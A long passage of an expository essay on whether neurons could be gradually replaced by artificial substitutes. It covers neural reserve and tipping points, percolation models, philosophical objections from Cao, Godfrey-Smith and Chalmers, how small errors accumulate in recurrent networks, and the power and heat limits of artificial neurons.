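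*Mechanisms Leading to Rhythm Cessation in the Respiratory PreBötzinger Complex* (Song, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) investigates why the rhythm stops by simulating a network of 330 such neurons, each with about 41 inputs from the others. Randomly deleting about 39 neurons, or 12%, ended the rhythm. Signals from any remaining neuron could still reach all the others, but activity spread too slowly. Each burst begins when a few excitable neurons fire and recruit others, which recruit more. In the model, a full burst followed only if recruitment reached about one new neuron per millisecond, and the deletions slowed it below that rate. In one silenced network, briefly stimulating four neurons still set off a full burst.

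The model declined in steps. In one run, about 140 neurons were strongly active at first. After four deletions, the number alternated between about 140 and 67. It had settled at 67 after ten deletions and dropped to 39 after 20. Stopping the rhythm took about 20 deletions when the simulation first removed the neurons with the strongest burst-generating current, compared with about 46 when it removed those with the weakest first.

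### Hidden losses in Parkinson's disease

Other parts of the brain have a larger reserve. In Parkinson's disease, neurons in the substantia nigra gradually die. These neurons supply dopamine to the striatum, which helps control movement. Textbooks and reviews often state that symptoms appear only after the loss of 50% to 80% of the neurons or their dopamine.

Newer estimates are lower. Heng, Malek and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Loss in Early Parkinson's Disease*, pooled brain scans of 423 patients from 27 studies and analysed another 1,436 scans from a single large study. They put the loss at 35% to 45% within a year of diagnosis. The scans detect a protein that surviving neurons make less of as the disease progresses, so they tend to overstate how many neurons have died. Heng, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Predominance of Ferroptotic Cell Death Mechanisms in Substantia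 Nigra Neurodegeneration*, counted neurons in tissue taken after death from 23 patients and 12 controls, and estimated a loss of about 40% at diagnosis. But they extrapolated backwards to get that figure, and neuron loss in their sample had no significant relationship with how long the patient had been ill. *Early Degeneration of Both Dopaminergic and Serotonergic Axons*, a review of earlier cell counts, favours about 30%, while another review, *Levodopa treatment*, gives a range of 30% to 70%. A third to a half seems a reasonable summary.

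This reserve is substantial, but there is little sign that function fails suddenly when it runs out. In the large scan study, the loss grew gradually from about 45% in the first year after diagnosis to 61% after more than five years. A review titled *Parkinson’s Disease* notes that some movement abnormalities tend to appear several years before the classic symptoms. The "onset" of the disease therefore partly reflects when someone notices a problem and sees a doctor.

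Patients with symptoms on only one side of the body come closest to the dummy example. Scans showed that the half of the brain controlling their unaffected side had already lost more than a third of its dopamine signal. If an engineer had replaced a comparable share of the dopamine neurons there with dummies, an ordinary neurological examination might have found nothing wrong.

Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, propose a mechanism by which a circuit could lose many neurons without showing it, and without rewiring. Suppose two neurons inhibit each other and each fires 150 times a second, and the next cell responds to the total of 300. If one dies, the other is freed from its inhibition and doubles its rate, so the total stays at 300.

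In a simulated network of 32 neurons, this mechanism coped with the random loss of 70% to 80% of them. But the last remaining neurons had to fire at unrealistic rates, and when the simulation capped firing at 80 spikes a second, the network tolerated losses of only 40% to 50%. It did worse when the losses weren't random. If all the neurons that represented one part of a signal died, the network lost that part, even if the other neurons were healthy. Barrett and colleagues found some support for their theory in recordings from fish, crickets and mammalian visual cortex, though they say it still needs a strict test.

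### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons treat some severe epilepsies by removing or disconnecting an entire cerebral hemisphere. The patient loses roughly a tenth of the brain's neurons, because about four-fifths of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, which the operation leaves in place. People often describe these patients as living with half a brain, but their cases don't show that a person could manage with half of their neurons replaced by dummies.

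The outcomes are still remarkable. *Hemihydranencephaly* cites a series of 71 children whose cognitive performance changed little after surgery. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* reports that six patients (26%) had significant cognitive impairment, and most of these had shown signs of it before the operation. The others could attend a normal school or one adapted to their motor problems, and two completed university. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) describes six children who, between the ages of four and eight, lost the use of the left hemisphere, which usually handles language. Their verbal comprehension returned to normal after three to eight years, but they remained weak at some things, such as repeating words and judging grammar.

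The surgery also causes permanent losses. Patients lose fine control of the opposite hand and foot, according to *Getting the best outcomes from epilepsy surgery*, which adds that surgeons generally reserve the operation for people who have already lost useful function in that hand. *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen's encephalitis* reports on 44 patients with Rasmussen's encephalitis, an inflammatory disease of one hemisphere. After surgery, cognition was stable in 64% and gross movement in 54%, so a sizeable minority did change.

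Comparisons of patients before and after surgery probably overstate the brain's reserve. The diseased hemisphere was often contributing little, or disrupting the healthy one with seizures, so much of it was already something like a dummy before surgery. Most of these patients were also children, whose brains reorganize more readily. *Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the adult cases, a man studied six years after an operation that followed a massive stroke. He functioned well, and the networks in his remaining hemisphere were more strongly connected to one another than those of 20 healthy people. But he is one person, and doctors are more likely to write up a good recovery than a poor one.

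People can live with the loss of around eight billion cortical neurons, while the loss of about 85 brainstem neurons stopped the breathing rhythm in a slice of mouse brain. The children who recovered language after losing a hemisphere did so because the remaining living tissue spent years learning to do something new, not because the other hemisphere contained a spare set of identical neurons.

### Phase transitions and connected networks

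In physics, a phase transition is a change in the collective behaviour of a large system when some quantity crosses a critical value, as when water freezes. Percolation theory, which studies how networks stay connected or break into separate pieces, has a simple example that seems relevant to losing neurons.

In a large network with links placed at random, where each neuron has c links on average, nearly all the neurons belong to one giant connected cluster. If neurons are lost at random until only a fraction s survives, a survivor reached through a link from another survivor has about c other links, and about s × c of those lead to survivors. If s × c is more than 1, each step opens more than one new path, and the chain of survivors can spread through the whole network. If it is less than 1, the chain dies out and only small clusters remain.

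The giant cluster therefore vanishes when the surviving fraction falls below 1/c. This threshold is 20% for c = 5 and 0.1% for c = 1,000, and many neurons in the brain have closer to 1,000 connections than 5. *Network resilience* (2020), a review of the field, states the same result as a critical removed fraction of 1 − 1/c.

The giant cluster shrinks steeply but without a jump. With c = 5, it contains about 80% of the surviving neurons when 40% of the neurons are left, 58% when 30% are left and 18% when 22% are left, and it disappears at 20%. Random loss is also a relatively gentle test. *Network robustness and fragility* shows that a network with a few very well-connected nodes, such as the internet, can survive a lot of random damage but still break up quickly if it loses those nodes first.

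The formula implies that a brain could lose 99% of its neurons and stay connected, but even if it did, it wouldn't work. In Song and colleagues' breathing model, each neuron has about 41 inputs, so the formula predicts that the network would stay connected until about 98% of the neurons were gone, but the rhythm stopped when 12% were gone. Simple percolation assumes that one intact link is enough to pass on a signal, whereas most neurons fire only when many of their inputs are active at nearly the same time.

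### Neurons that need a quorum

In *Percolation in living neural networks* (2010), Breskin, Soriano and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel studied this requirement in cultures of about 250,000 rat hippocampal neurons grown on glass. They applied an electrical pulse to the whole culture, raised the voltage in small steps, and counted how many neurons in a sample fired each time. In an untreated culture, a few sensitive neurons were enough to set off all the others, so the share of neurons firing jumped from almost none to almost all.

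The team then added increasing doses of a drug that blocks receptors at excitatory synapses. As the synapses weakened, the largest group of neurons that fired together shrank. It disappeared when the synapses were at about 36% of their normal strength, or 24% if the team had also blocked inhibition. Near the point where it disappeared, the group's size followed a smooth power law. Every neuron was still alive, and the network recovered when the team washed the drug out.

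The follow-up paper, *Quorum Percolation in Living Neural Networks* (Cohen, Keselman and colleagues, 2010), added the rule that a neuron fires only if at least m of its inputs fire. It estimated m at about 15 in a healthy culture, where neurons had an average of between 50 and 150 inputs. Halving the strength of the synapses doubles m to about 30. With this rule, the model reproduced both the sudden ignition of the untreated culture and the break-up of the weakened one.

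The same rule shows what would happen if neurons died instead. Suppose each neuron in a network has 50 inputs on average and needs 15 of them to be active. In simple percolation, the critical surviving fraction is 1/50, or 2%. But when only 30% of the neurons survive, the average neuron has just 15 inputs left, and all of them would have to fire together. The network fails before that point because some neurons have fewer inputs than average, and when they fall silent, others lose input too. If the number of inputs varies randomly around the average and the survivors have to keep one another active without outside input, the critical surviving fraction is about 45%.

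The need for a quorum also makes the failure more abrupt. When just over 45% of the neurons remain, about 87% of the survivors can still keep one another active, but just below that level none can. These figures illustrate the effect and don't predict where a brain would fail, since living neurons can strengthen their remaining synapses and the calculation leaves out inhibition. Still, an experimenter who replaced 40% of such a network with dummies might find most of the remaining neurons firing, even though replacing another 15% of the original network would make it collapse.

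### Different doses for losing and regaining consciousness

Anaesthetics change a brain's state without killing neurons, so researchers can study the change in both directions. *Network resilience* describes several ways a system can respond to slowly changing conditions. It may change gradually, or it may change abruptly at a threshold and reverse at the same one. It may also have two stable states under the same conditions, like a ball that can rest in either of two hollows. As conditions worsen, the hollow holding the ball becomes shallower and finally disappears, and the ball rolls into the other one. The point at which the hollow disappears is an example of a bifurcation. Conditions usually have to improve well past that point before the ball rolls back. This difference between the two directions is called hysteresis.

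Anaesthesia appears to show it. *A Conserved Behavioral State Barrier Impedes Transitions between Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness and Wakefulness* found that flies and mice stopped responding at higher concentrations of anaesthetic than those at which they started responding again. The researchers argued that the time drugs take to enter and leave the brain couldn't account for the whole gap, partly because certain mutations that affect sleep widened or closed it without any obvious effect on how the body handled the drug. They called the brain's resistance to changing state "neural inertia".

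Recordings from brain tissue support the same conclusion. *Characterization of Phase Transition in the Thalamocortical System* reports that consciousness was lost at a higher drug concentration than it returned at, even within an individual brain, and that it returned more slowly than it was lost. *Differences between natural sleep and the anesthetic state* cites evidence that the slow brain waves typical of anaesthesia persist as people wake, even when very little of the drug remains.

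Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap and how abrupt the transitions are. Much of the early evidence came from groups of animals, and a group's curve will slope gently even if each mouse becomes unresponsive abruptly, as long as each does so at a different dose. Wasilczuk, Meng and McKinstry-Wu (2022), in *Electroencephalographic Evidence for Individual Neural Inertia in Mice That Decreases With Time*, therefore measured inertia in individual mice and found that it shrank over time. That would make sense if a brain at a constant dose flips randomly between responsive and unresponsive states, because its starting state would matter less as it had more chances to flip. *The Inert Brain* suggests instead that neural inertia is a form of sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after ordinary sleep.

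What switches is also uncertain. *Take Off, Landing, and Fly Anesthesia* (Sanders and Maze, 2013) distinguishes unresponsiveness from unconsciousness and from disconnection, meaning unawareness of one's surroundings. Animal studies mostly measure responsiveness, but a dreaming person can be unresponsive and still have vivid experiences. An abrupt change in responses therefore doesn't show that experience has a tipping point.

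An anaesthetic affects neurons all over the brain and wears off, so it is only a loose model for dummies. But if brains have hysteresis, a brain that stopped because it had too many bad devices might not restart when the surgeon removed the last few installed. Likewise, a complete set of good devices might sustain activity already under way but need help to start it.

### A threshold for loss does not limit good substitutes

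In the breathing experiment, the rhythm stopped because nothing was doing the dead neurons' work. Perfect substitutes would do that work, so an experimenter could replace 85 of the neurons, or all 564, without using up any of the reserve. The experiment therefore doesn't show that replacement has to stop at about 15%. Substitutes that work but make small errors might cause trouble, but we can't work out from a threshold for dead neurons how many it would take.

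The threshold does show how much a given test can reveal. Suppose a share d of the devices are dummies and the rest are perfect. The imaginary circuit fails when f × d is greater than 0.3. At f = 0.2, it works even if every device is a dummy. A success at f = 0.5 shows that at most 60% are dummies, and a success at f = 0.9 lowers that limit to 33%. Full replacement works only if d is at most 30%, which a pass-or-fail test in this example can't establish at any f below 1.

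Experimenters can learn much more by using up the reserve first. If they disable 30 of the 100 neurons, the circuit is at its limit. Replacing one working neuron with a dummy would then stop the circuit, while a perfect substitute would keep it running, so a success at f = 0.01 rules out a dummy altogether. Similarly, the lobster experiment was informative because the rhythm had already faltered without the living cell. In the breathing slice, an experimenter could destroy neurons until the rhythm stopped, then see whether artificial ones restored it and kept it going.

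Another approach is to measure the firing rates of the living neurons near a substitute. If Barrett and colleagues are right about compensation, neurons near a dummy should change their firing rates at once, even while the circuit's output stays normal. A good substitute should leave those rates unchanged. This check could expose a dummy at very small f, when a behavioural test would detect nothing.

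Experimenters could also look for signs that a threshold is close. *Network resilience* explains that a system near certain kinds of tipping point fluctuates more and recovers more slowly from small disturbances. The breathing slices became irregular before they stopped, which may have been such a sign. If a circuit recovered from a small disturbance as quickly at f = 0.5 as at f = 0, that would be better evidence than normal output alone that it was not close to a threshold. Some abrupt failures, however, may come without these signs.

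## Can a substitute do everything a neuron does, and do small differences add up?

A real substitute would probably do most of a neuron's job but get parts of it slightly wrong. Whether a whole brain could run on such devices depends on how much that job includes and whether the errors cancel or build up as f rises.

### What a neuron does besides firing

Rosa Cao's *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* argues that a neuron does much more than receive and send spikes. Cao thinks it unlikely that a brain's mental states could also occur in a system made of very different materials, although many philosophers have assumed they could. The reason is that what a part has to do limits what it can be made of. A window pane can be glass or acrylic but not steel. If it also had to bend, conduct electricity and block X-rays, very few materials would work. Neurons also do many things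 at once, so there may be just as few materials that would work for a substitute.

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, summarizes Cao's main examples, starting with timing. Signals take time to travel along a neuron's branches, so the length of a branch affects when a signal arrives. A spike in a thin axon may travel at about half a metre per second, so an extra millimetre of branch delays it by two milliseconds. Such a delay can matter because many synapses grow stronger if an input arrives just before the receiving cell fires, and weaker if it arrives just after. A chip could easily reproduce a delay, but someone would have to measure it for each of the neuron's thousands of connections.

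A neuron's membrane also contains tens of thousands of ion channels, which differ in how they respond to voltage and to particular chemicals. The electronic lobster neuron restored a rhythm without reproducing most of these channels, so a substitute may not have to copy them all. But a channel that makes no difference in a dish might matter when a hormone arrives or the temperature changes.

Signaling by nitric oxide is harder to reproduce. Active neurons can produce this gas, which passes through cell membranes and acts on the machinery inside nearby cells, including cells the neuron has no synapse with. A device that sends and receives signals only at synapses would neither send this signal nor respond to it.

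Other influences come from outside the neuron. Cao cites evidence that astrocytes, a common type of glia, affect neural activity in slices of hippocampus and directly control some behaviours in fruit flies, including startle responses. Blood flow and the chemicals in blood also affect neurons. Inside the neuron, slow changes build up without immediately altering its spikes.

Cao argues more generally that the brain's upkeep isn't separate from its signalling. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. An engineer therefore can't simply leave out everything that looks like metabolism.

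Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, also points to the slow electrical rhythms that an EEG picks up from the scalp. These depend partly on ion movements too weak to trigger a spike. In fly experiments that Godfrey-Smith describes, one such rhythm synchronized with the flicker of whichever object the fly was attending to. If these rhythms influence how neurons behave, a chip that only relayed spikes would leave out part of what the neuron contributes.

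Schwitzgebel concludes that matching a neuron's full input-output profile would probably take another biological neuron. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* reports that the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta reached a similar conclusion in 2024, but argues that a duplicate needs only the causal powers relevant to whatever one is trying to reproduce. By this standard, a total artificial heart duplicates a heart, even though it doesn't release hormones as a living heart does.

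Neuroscientists know much less about which features of a neuron matter than physiologists know about what a heart is for. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific capacities under restricted conditions, and has doubts mainly about reproducing everything a brain does at once. This fits existing devices, which succeed at narrow tasks.

Electronic devices can also do some chemical jobs. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes a device that Keene and colleagues connected to dopamine-releasing cells in 2020. The dopamine produced plasticity in the device, much as it might at a living synapse. So Cao's list is good evidence that a chip that only relays spikes would be an incomplete substitute, but weaker evidence that no artificial device could do what a neuron does.

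### What living neighbours can cover for

Suppose that every neuron in a patch of cortex releases the same amount of nitric oxide, and that substitutes release none. Replacing 1% of the neurons lowers the level of the gas by 1%, which would probably make little difference. Replacing 90% leaves only a tenth of the normal level. A test that replaces only a small fraction of the neurons could therefore succeed even though the substitutes release no nitric oxide.

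Laboratory conditions could also hide something a substitute fails to do. Cao points out that neurons grown in culture have unusual sets of receptors, and that brain slices tend to oscillate in ways rarely seen in living animals. A device that works with such tissue might lack something that neighbouring neurons would need inside a body.

Chalmers answers part of this. If glia turn out to matter, they count as components of the brain's functional organization, and the imagined surgeons replace them too. Chemistry also matters less as more neighbouring chips connect digitally, until it matters only where chips meet living cells.

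This works well for the upkeep of cells. Neurons supply one another with growth factors, proteins that help keep cells alive, but a chip doesn't need them. Once every cell that needed these proteins is gone, nothing has to supply them.

It also suggests that gradual replacement could be hardest in the middle. Suppose the substitutes don't make some protein, so that each living cell's shortage of it is proportional to f, the fraction of neurons replaced. The number of living cells that need the protein is proportional to 1 − f, so the total shortage is proportional to f × (1 − f), which is zero at both ends and greatest at f = 0.5. The patient might die halfway through even if a brain with every neuron replaced would have worked.

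Signalling roles don't disappear in the same way. If nitric oxide from active neurons changes the strength of nearby synapses, a brain made of chips would learn differently unless something reproduced that effect. Engineers could perhaps have each chip broadcast its activity to every chip within a certain distance. But they would have to know about the effect and its size, and for a molecule like ATP, they would also have to work out which of its effects were signals.

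Chalmers's reply protects the principle of organizational invariance, since anything that turns out to matter is added to the list of parts to replace. But a longer list weakens the claim that replacing a whole brain is feasible. A human brain has roughly as many glia as neurons, so replacing both would about double the number of cells to copy.

### How similar is similar enough?

Godfrey-Smith objects to the idea of a perfect functional duplicate because, in his view, functional similarity comes in degrees. If some process takes a millisecond longer in the artificial brain, or two parallel processes are slightly less synchronized, it makes little sense to ask whether the duplicate is still "perfect". Similarity in behaviour also comes in degrees. A person who lifts an arm twice may lift it a millimetre higher the second time, and whether that counts as the same action depends on how finely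 one describes it.

Chalmers's definition allows for this up to a point, because it compares systems at a chosen level of detail. Two digital clocks that both go from 10:42 to 10:43 match exactly at the level of displayed minutes, even if the voltages inside them differ slightly.

But the match lasts only if the finer differences never affect the coarser states. Digital circuits ensure this by restoring every signal to 0 or 1 at each step, so a slightly low voltage does no harm. A neuron does something similar when it fires, because a spike is about the same size whether the input only just reached the threshold or went well past it. But the neuron doesn't correct timing errors. A late input tends to produce a late spike, and if several inputs have to arrive together, a delay of a few milliseconds can prevent the spike. Nobody has shown that a brain has a level of detail, other than an extremely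 fine one, below which differences never affect the coarser levels.

Godfrey-Smith therefore expects small differences to accumulate during replacement: "First a little, then a lot." He compares the patient's history with the replacement to the history the same patient would have had without it. A brain changes over the years anyway, so it's no objection that the patient is different at the end.

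### Staying within the noise

When Godfrey-Smith presented this argument at an online New York University event in 2023, Chalmers answered with a passage from his 1996 book, *The Conscious Mind*. In it, he was replying to the worry that a digital simulation has to round numbers off, whereas a brain varies continuously. In some systems, a tiny rounding error can grow and have large effects.

Chalmers replies that brains are noisy. Molecules jostle, channels open at random, and synapses sometimes fail to release transmitter, so no process in a brain can depend on unlimited precision. Suppose random fluctuations swamp any detail finer than one part in 10¹⁰. A simulation accurate to one part in 10²⁰ would then have all the precision the brain could use. It might still behave differently from the brain on a given occasion, but only in a way the brain itself might have behaved if the noise had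 been slightly different. He concludes that for duplicating cognitive capacities, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing".

Godfrey-Smith counts the noise as a functional feature of living systems, so a quieter device would differ from a neuron in that respect. Chalmers had already suggested that a simulation could imitate the noise. Godfrey-Smith's stronger answer is that neurons change through their normal activity and don't respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice. Comparing single operations therefore misses most of the difference, because the rules the cell follows keep changing and small discrepancies in how they change will compound.

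How large these discrepancies grow depends on whether anything shrinks them, as with errors passed from one stage of processing to the next. Suppose a random nudge, typically one unit in size, shifts a substitute each day relative to where the living neuron would have been. If nothing corrects it, the typical gap grows with the square root of time and reaches 100 units after 10,000 days, or about 27 years. If some process removes a tenth of the gap each day, the typical gap levels off at about 2.3 units.

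Chalmers could also apply the noise argument to whole histories. If a living brain restarted from the same state with different random noise, its synapses would also drift away from those of the first run. Drift in an artificial brain is then harmless as long as it stays within the range of histories the living brain might have had. This seems a good reply to the objection that small differences add up, but it requires the substitutes to copy how neurons learn as well as how they fire.

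The range may also be narrow for some neurons. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (2015), Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues recorded from neurons in mice that were touching objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch. The number of spikes varied so little from touch to touch that the variation was often at the theoretical minimum. A substitute for one of these cells would have much less room for error than one for a cell that fires erratically.

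A substitute can also stay within the noise on every trial and still be wrong on average. If a neuron's response to a certain input varies by about 30% from trial to trial, a substitute whose responses average 3% too high would be almost impossible to detect in a single trial. But when a later cell adds up signals from many neurons, their noise partly cancels, while a 3% excess shared by every substitute does not.

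### When errors cancel

Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 inputs of equal size, each from a substitute that is typically wrong by 1%. If the errors are independent, some inputs are too large and others too small, so the errors partly cancel. The typical error in the sum then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. It is 1% of one input times √10,000, which equals one whole input, or 0.01% of the total.

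If all the substitutes share the same 1% error, the sum is also off by 1%, or 100 times as much, and adding more inputs doesn't reduce the error.

Shared errors are a realistic worry. Devices from one factory would have the same design and might drift in the same direction with temperature or age. If the designers overlooked nitric oxide, every device would lack it. Living neurons can share errors too, for example when a fever warms them all, but brains have had a long time to evolve ways of coping with fevers.

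Shared errors are also easier to find. If a neuron's single responses vary by 30%, an experimenter would need around 22,500 trials to measure its average response to within about 0.2%. At one trial a second, these would take more than six hours, and the neuron might change during them, as Godfrey-Smith would expect. But an error that all the devices share shows up in their average, so testing 22,500 pairs of neurons and substitutes once each would measure it with similar precision.

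### A network that feeds back on itself

Errors matter more when a network feeds its activity back into itself, as much of the cortex does. In a simple linear model, one unit of input produces one unit of activity, and each round then passes a fixed share of its activity, called the gain, to the next. With a gain of 0.98, the total activity is 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … = 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50, so the network amplifies its input 50 times.

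Now suppose that every substitute is 3% too strong. The gain, averaged over living neurons and substitutes, becomes 0.98 × (1 + 0.03f). Amplification rises from 50 to only about 51 at f = 0.01, but it reaches 59 at f = 0.1 and 189 at f = 0.5. Near f = 0.68, the gain reaches 1, so each round of activity is as large as the last and the total grows without limit.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of how many neurons a surgeon could replace. Real neurons have a maximum firing rate, and inhibition would restrain the activity, so growth "without limit" would in practice be something more like a seizure. The example still shows how a shared error of 3% can be almost invisible at small f and disastrous as f grows, even though no substitute has stopped working or become worse.

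The gain of 0.98 is the median estimate in *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular* (Wilting and Priesemann, 2019). The paper used recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex, cat visual cortex and rat hippocampus to estimate how many further spikes an extra spike triggers, on average, in the next 4 milliseconds. The estimates ranged from 0.963 to 0.998, and differences within this range matter a lot in the linear model. If substitutes were 3% too strong, a starting gain of 0.998 would lead to runaway activity at about f = 0.07. With a starting gain of 0.963, amplification would rise from 27 to 123 at f = 1, but activity would never run away.

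Wilting and Priesemann (2018), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, showed that recording only a small part of such a network usually leads to a severe underestimate of its risk of instability. In a simulation with a true ratio of 0.98, the conventional method estimated 0.21 from 50 neurons and 0.002 from one. Their own method recovered the correct ratio even from small samples.

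### Calibration and self-correction

Better calibration would help a great deal. If engineers discovered that all the devices were 3% too strong, they could turn them all down. To keep amplification within about 10% of normal at f = 1, the average error would have to stay below roughly 0.2% in either direction. Individual devices could be much less accurate than that, as long as their errors were independent and averaged close to zero. Devices that were too weak wouldn't cause a runaway, but if they were 3% too weak, amplification at f = 1 would fall from 50 to about 20, which might leave the patient sluggish.

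When a living neuron's average firing rate stays too high or too low, the cell also tends to adjust its synapses and sensitivity to bring the rate back, a process called homeostatic control. Cao notes that glia help by releasing a signalling protein. Networks of cultured neurons also seem to tune themselves without a brain around them. *Neuronal avalanche dynamics and functional connectivity elucidate information propagation in vitro* (2022) found that the ratio Wilting and Priesemann measured was almost always below 1 in such networks, often close to 0.99 but sometimes much lower.

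To keep the network at 0.98, the living neurons in the example would have to reduce their own gain by 3% × f/(1 − f).

| Replaced fraction f | Amplification without correction | Reduction that each living neuron must make |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 189 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 424 | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | Runaway | 27% |
| 0.97 | Runaway | 97% |
| 1 | Runaway | No living neurons left |

The living neurons hardly have to change when up to half of the neurons are replaced. At 97%, they have to almost stop firing, and soon after that no adjustment is large enough to compensate.

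Homeostatic control would also hide the error from the experimenters. Without it, they would see amplification rise from 50 to 59 at f = 0.1 and know to recalibrate. Homeostatic control would keep amplification at 50 until the living neurons could adjust no further, so they would do better to check whether those neurons were changing their sensitivity as replacement went on.

The obvious solution is to build homeostatic control into the substitutes, so that each device monitors its own average firing rate and turns itself down when the rate is too high. This would work at f = 1 as well as at f = 0.1, and the devices could then be fairly crude in other respects. But they would need the right target rate, and if every device had the same wrong target, that would be another shared error. Correcting the average rate also wouldn't correct errors in timing or learning.

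### One extra spike

A brain could be sensitive to errors much smaller than 3%. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. A single extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 additional spikes among the cells it connected to, and the firing rate of the surrounding network rose detectably.

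If each of those 28 spikes produced another 28, there would be 784 after two steps and almost 22,000 after three. Activity in the cortex doesn't grow like this, presumably because some of the extra spikes occur in inhibitory neurons, which prevent spikes elsewhere. This probably also explains much of the gap between London and colleagues' 28 and Wilting and Priesemann's 0.98, since 0.98 is the net effect on overall activity after extra and prevented spikes offset each other. An extra spike can therefore change which neurons fire while leaving the total almost the same.

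Work by London and colleagues suggests that a substitute need not get every spike exactly right. Their calculations implied that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts in a way that carries no information. A brain with that much noise could compute reliably by using firing rates, which average over many spikes, or by using very large, fast voltage changes, which they rarely saw. If the cortex relies mainly on rates, a device that occasionally adds or drops a spike does no more harm than the brain's own noise.

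A single substitute that got stuck firing could perhaps affect behaviour, even in a brain that copes well with random errors. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* cites an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which rodents detected the stimulation of a single cortical neuron. The stimulation produced a rapid train of spikes rather than one stray spike.

### Chaos and the long run

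A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow until its later path is completely different. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) tested for chaos in a detailed simulation of 31,346 neurons from rat cortex. The researchers saved the state of the network and restarted it twice, with different random noise each time. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as those in unrelated runs. They then used the same noise in both runs but added one spike to one neuron in one of them. The two runs still diverged completely, though it took longer.

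No substitute could follow the exact path of a chaotic system like this, but neither could the original brain if it started again. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, argue that missing the exact path may not matter. A chaotic system keeps to an attractor, the set of states that it settles into and then moves around in, so a digital system can leave the original's path and still behave the same way over the long run. They compare this to weather models. Small numerical errors soon ruin the forecast for a particular day, but the models still capture how hurricanes form, how large they grow and how fast they move.

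Klatzmann and Doerig mainly discuss whether consciousness requires brain activity to be continuous, and they ask anyone who thinks it does to explain why and test the claim. Their point about attractors is also useful for judging feasibility. Rounding errors are among the least worrying errors a substitute could make, because they disturb the system's state but barely change the rules by which that state changes. A substitute that is 3% too strong does change those rules, which can change the attractor.

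Edward Lorenz's 1963 model of heated fluid shows the difference between changing a system's state and changing its rules. One number in its three equations represents the strength of the heating, and at the usual value of 28 the model is chaotic. Rounding the starting state changes the path the model follows but not its attractor, the butterfly-shaped set of states that the path approaches. Reducing the heating by 3%, to about 27.2, alters the attractor slightly and leaves the model chaotic. Reducing it by 15%, to 23.8, makes the irregular motion eventually die away, and the model settles into a steady state. No one knows how large a change in a brain's rules would have a comparable effect.

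Brains have to respond reliably to particular events, so an artificial cortex would have to reproduce those responses as well as the usual long-run firing rates and rhythms. When Nolte and colleagues fed their simulated cortex signals like those it would receive from the thalamus, many neurons fired at the same times on every run, to within milliseconds. The signals briefly overcame the chaos in the network.

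## Can artificial neurons be scaled up to a whole brain?

Even if engineers had a substitute that copied a neuron well enough, they would need about 86 billion of them to replace a human brain, and they would have to power, cool, connect, install and maintain every one. Most of these problems are negligible at the values of f tested so far, so we can learn little about them from experiments with one or two devices.

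### Power and heat

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 0.23 nanowatts (billionths of a watt) per neuron. Abu-Hassan and colleagues report that their solid-state version of a neuron from the breathing circuit used 139 nanowatts. Eighty-six billion of these, one for each neuron in the brain, would draw about 12 kilowatts, 600 times as much as a brain.

That comparison somewhat overstates the device's power needs. The device was firing 240 times a second, whereas the average neuron probably fires about once a second or less, and the team hadn't optimized it for low power. Each spike used 579 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). If power fell in proportion to the firing rate, 86 billion devices firing once a second would draw about 50 watts. But circuits also use some power between spikes, so the real figure would lie between 50 watts and 12 kilowatts.

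Newer devices vary widely in how much power they use. In *An ion-electronic hybrid artificial neuron with a widely tunable frequency* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues combined a memristor with an iron solution and used the device to drive cockroach motor nerves. It needs about a milliwatt when it fires around 1,000 times a second. At that rate, 86 billion of them, one for each neuron in a human brain, would draw about 86 megawatts, the output of a small power station. Li and colleagues expect a different memristor to reduce this considerably.

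At the other extreme, *Integrated artificial neurons from metal halide perovskites* (2025) reports 20 to 60 picojoules per spike, compared with about 100 for a living neuron. At one spike a second, 86 billion of these artificial neurons would need only 2 to 5 watts. However, the per-spike figure covers only the energy of a single capacitor in the circuit, and nothing else an artificial brain would need.

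*A 1.6-fJ/Spike Subthreshold Analog Spiking Neuron in 28 nm CMOS* (2024) describes the silicon neuron with the lowest figure, 1.6 femtojoules (0.0016 picojoules) per spike. Energy per spike is average power divided by firing rate, and this circuit can fire 300,000 times a second. At that rate, it uses about 0.5 nanowatts, or 41 watts for 86 billion neurons. Slowing the circuit to a brain's pace would save some of that power, but each spike would then use much more than 1.6 femtojoules because current leaks between spikes. Multiplying 1.6 femtojoules by 86 billion neurons and one spike a second therefore gives an estimate that is much too low, about 0.14 milliwatts.

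Power matters partly because it turns into heat. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a 2026 review, puts the power density that living tissue can generally tolerate at about 80 milliwatts per square centimetre. A square centimetre of human cortex contains roughly 8 million neurons. If all of them were replaced with devices that each used 139 nanowatts, the devices would produce about 1.1 watts, or 14 times the limit. Replacing only 7% of the neurons would be enough to reach it.

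The limit exists to protect living tissue, so it would matter less near f = 1. A fully artificial brain could have its own cooling system, as long as the heat didn't damage the rest of the head.

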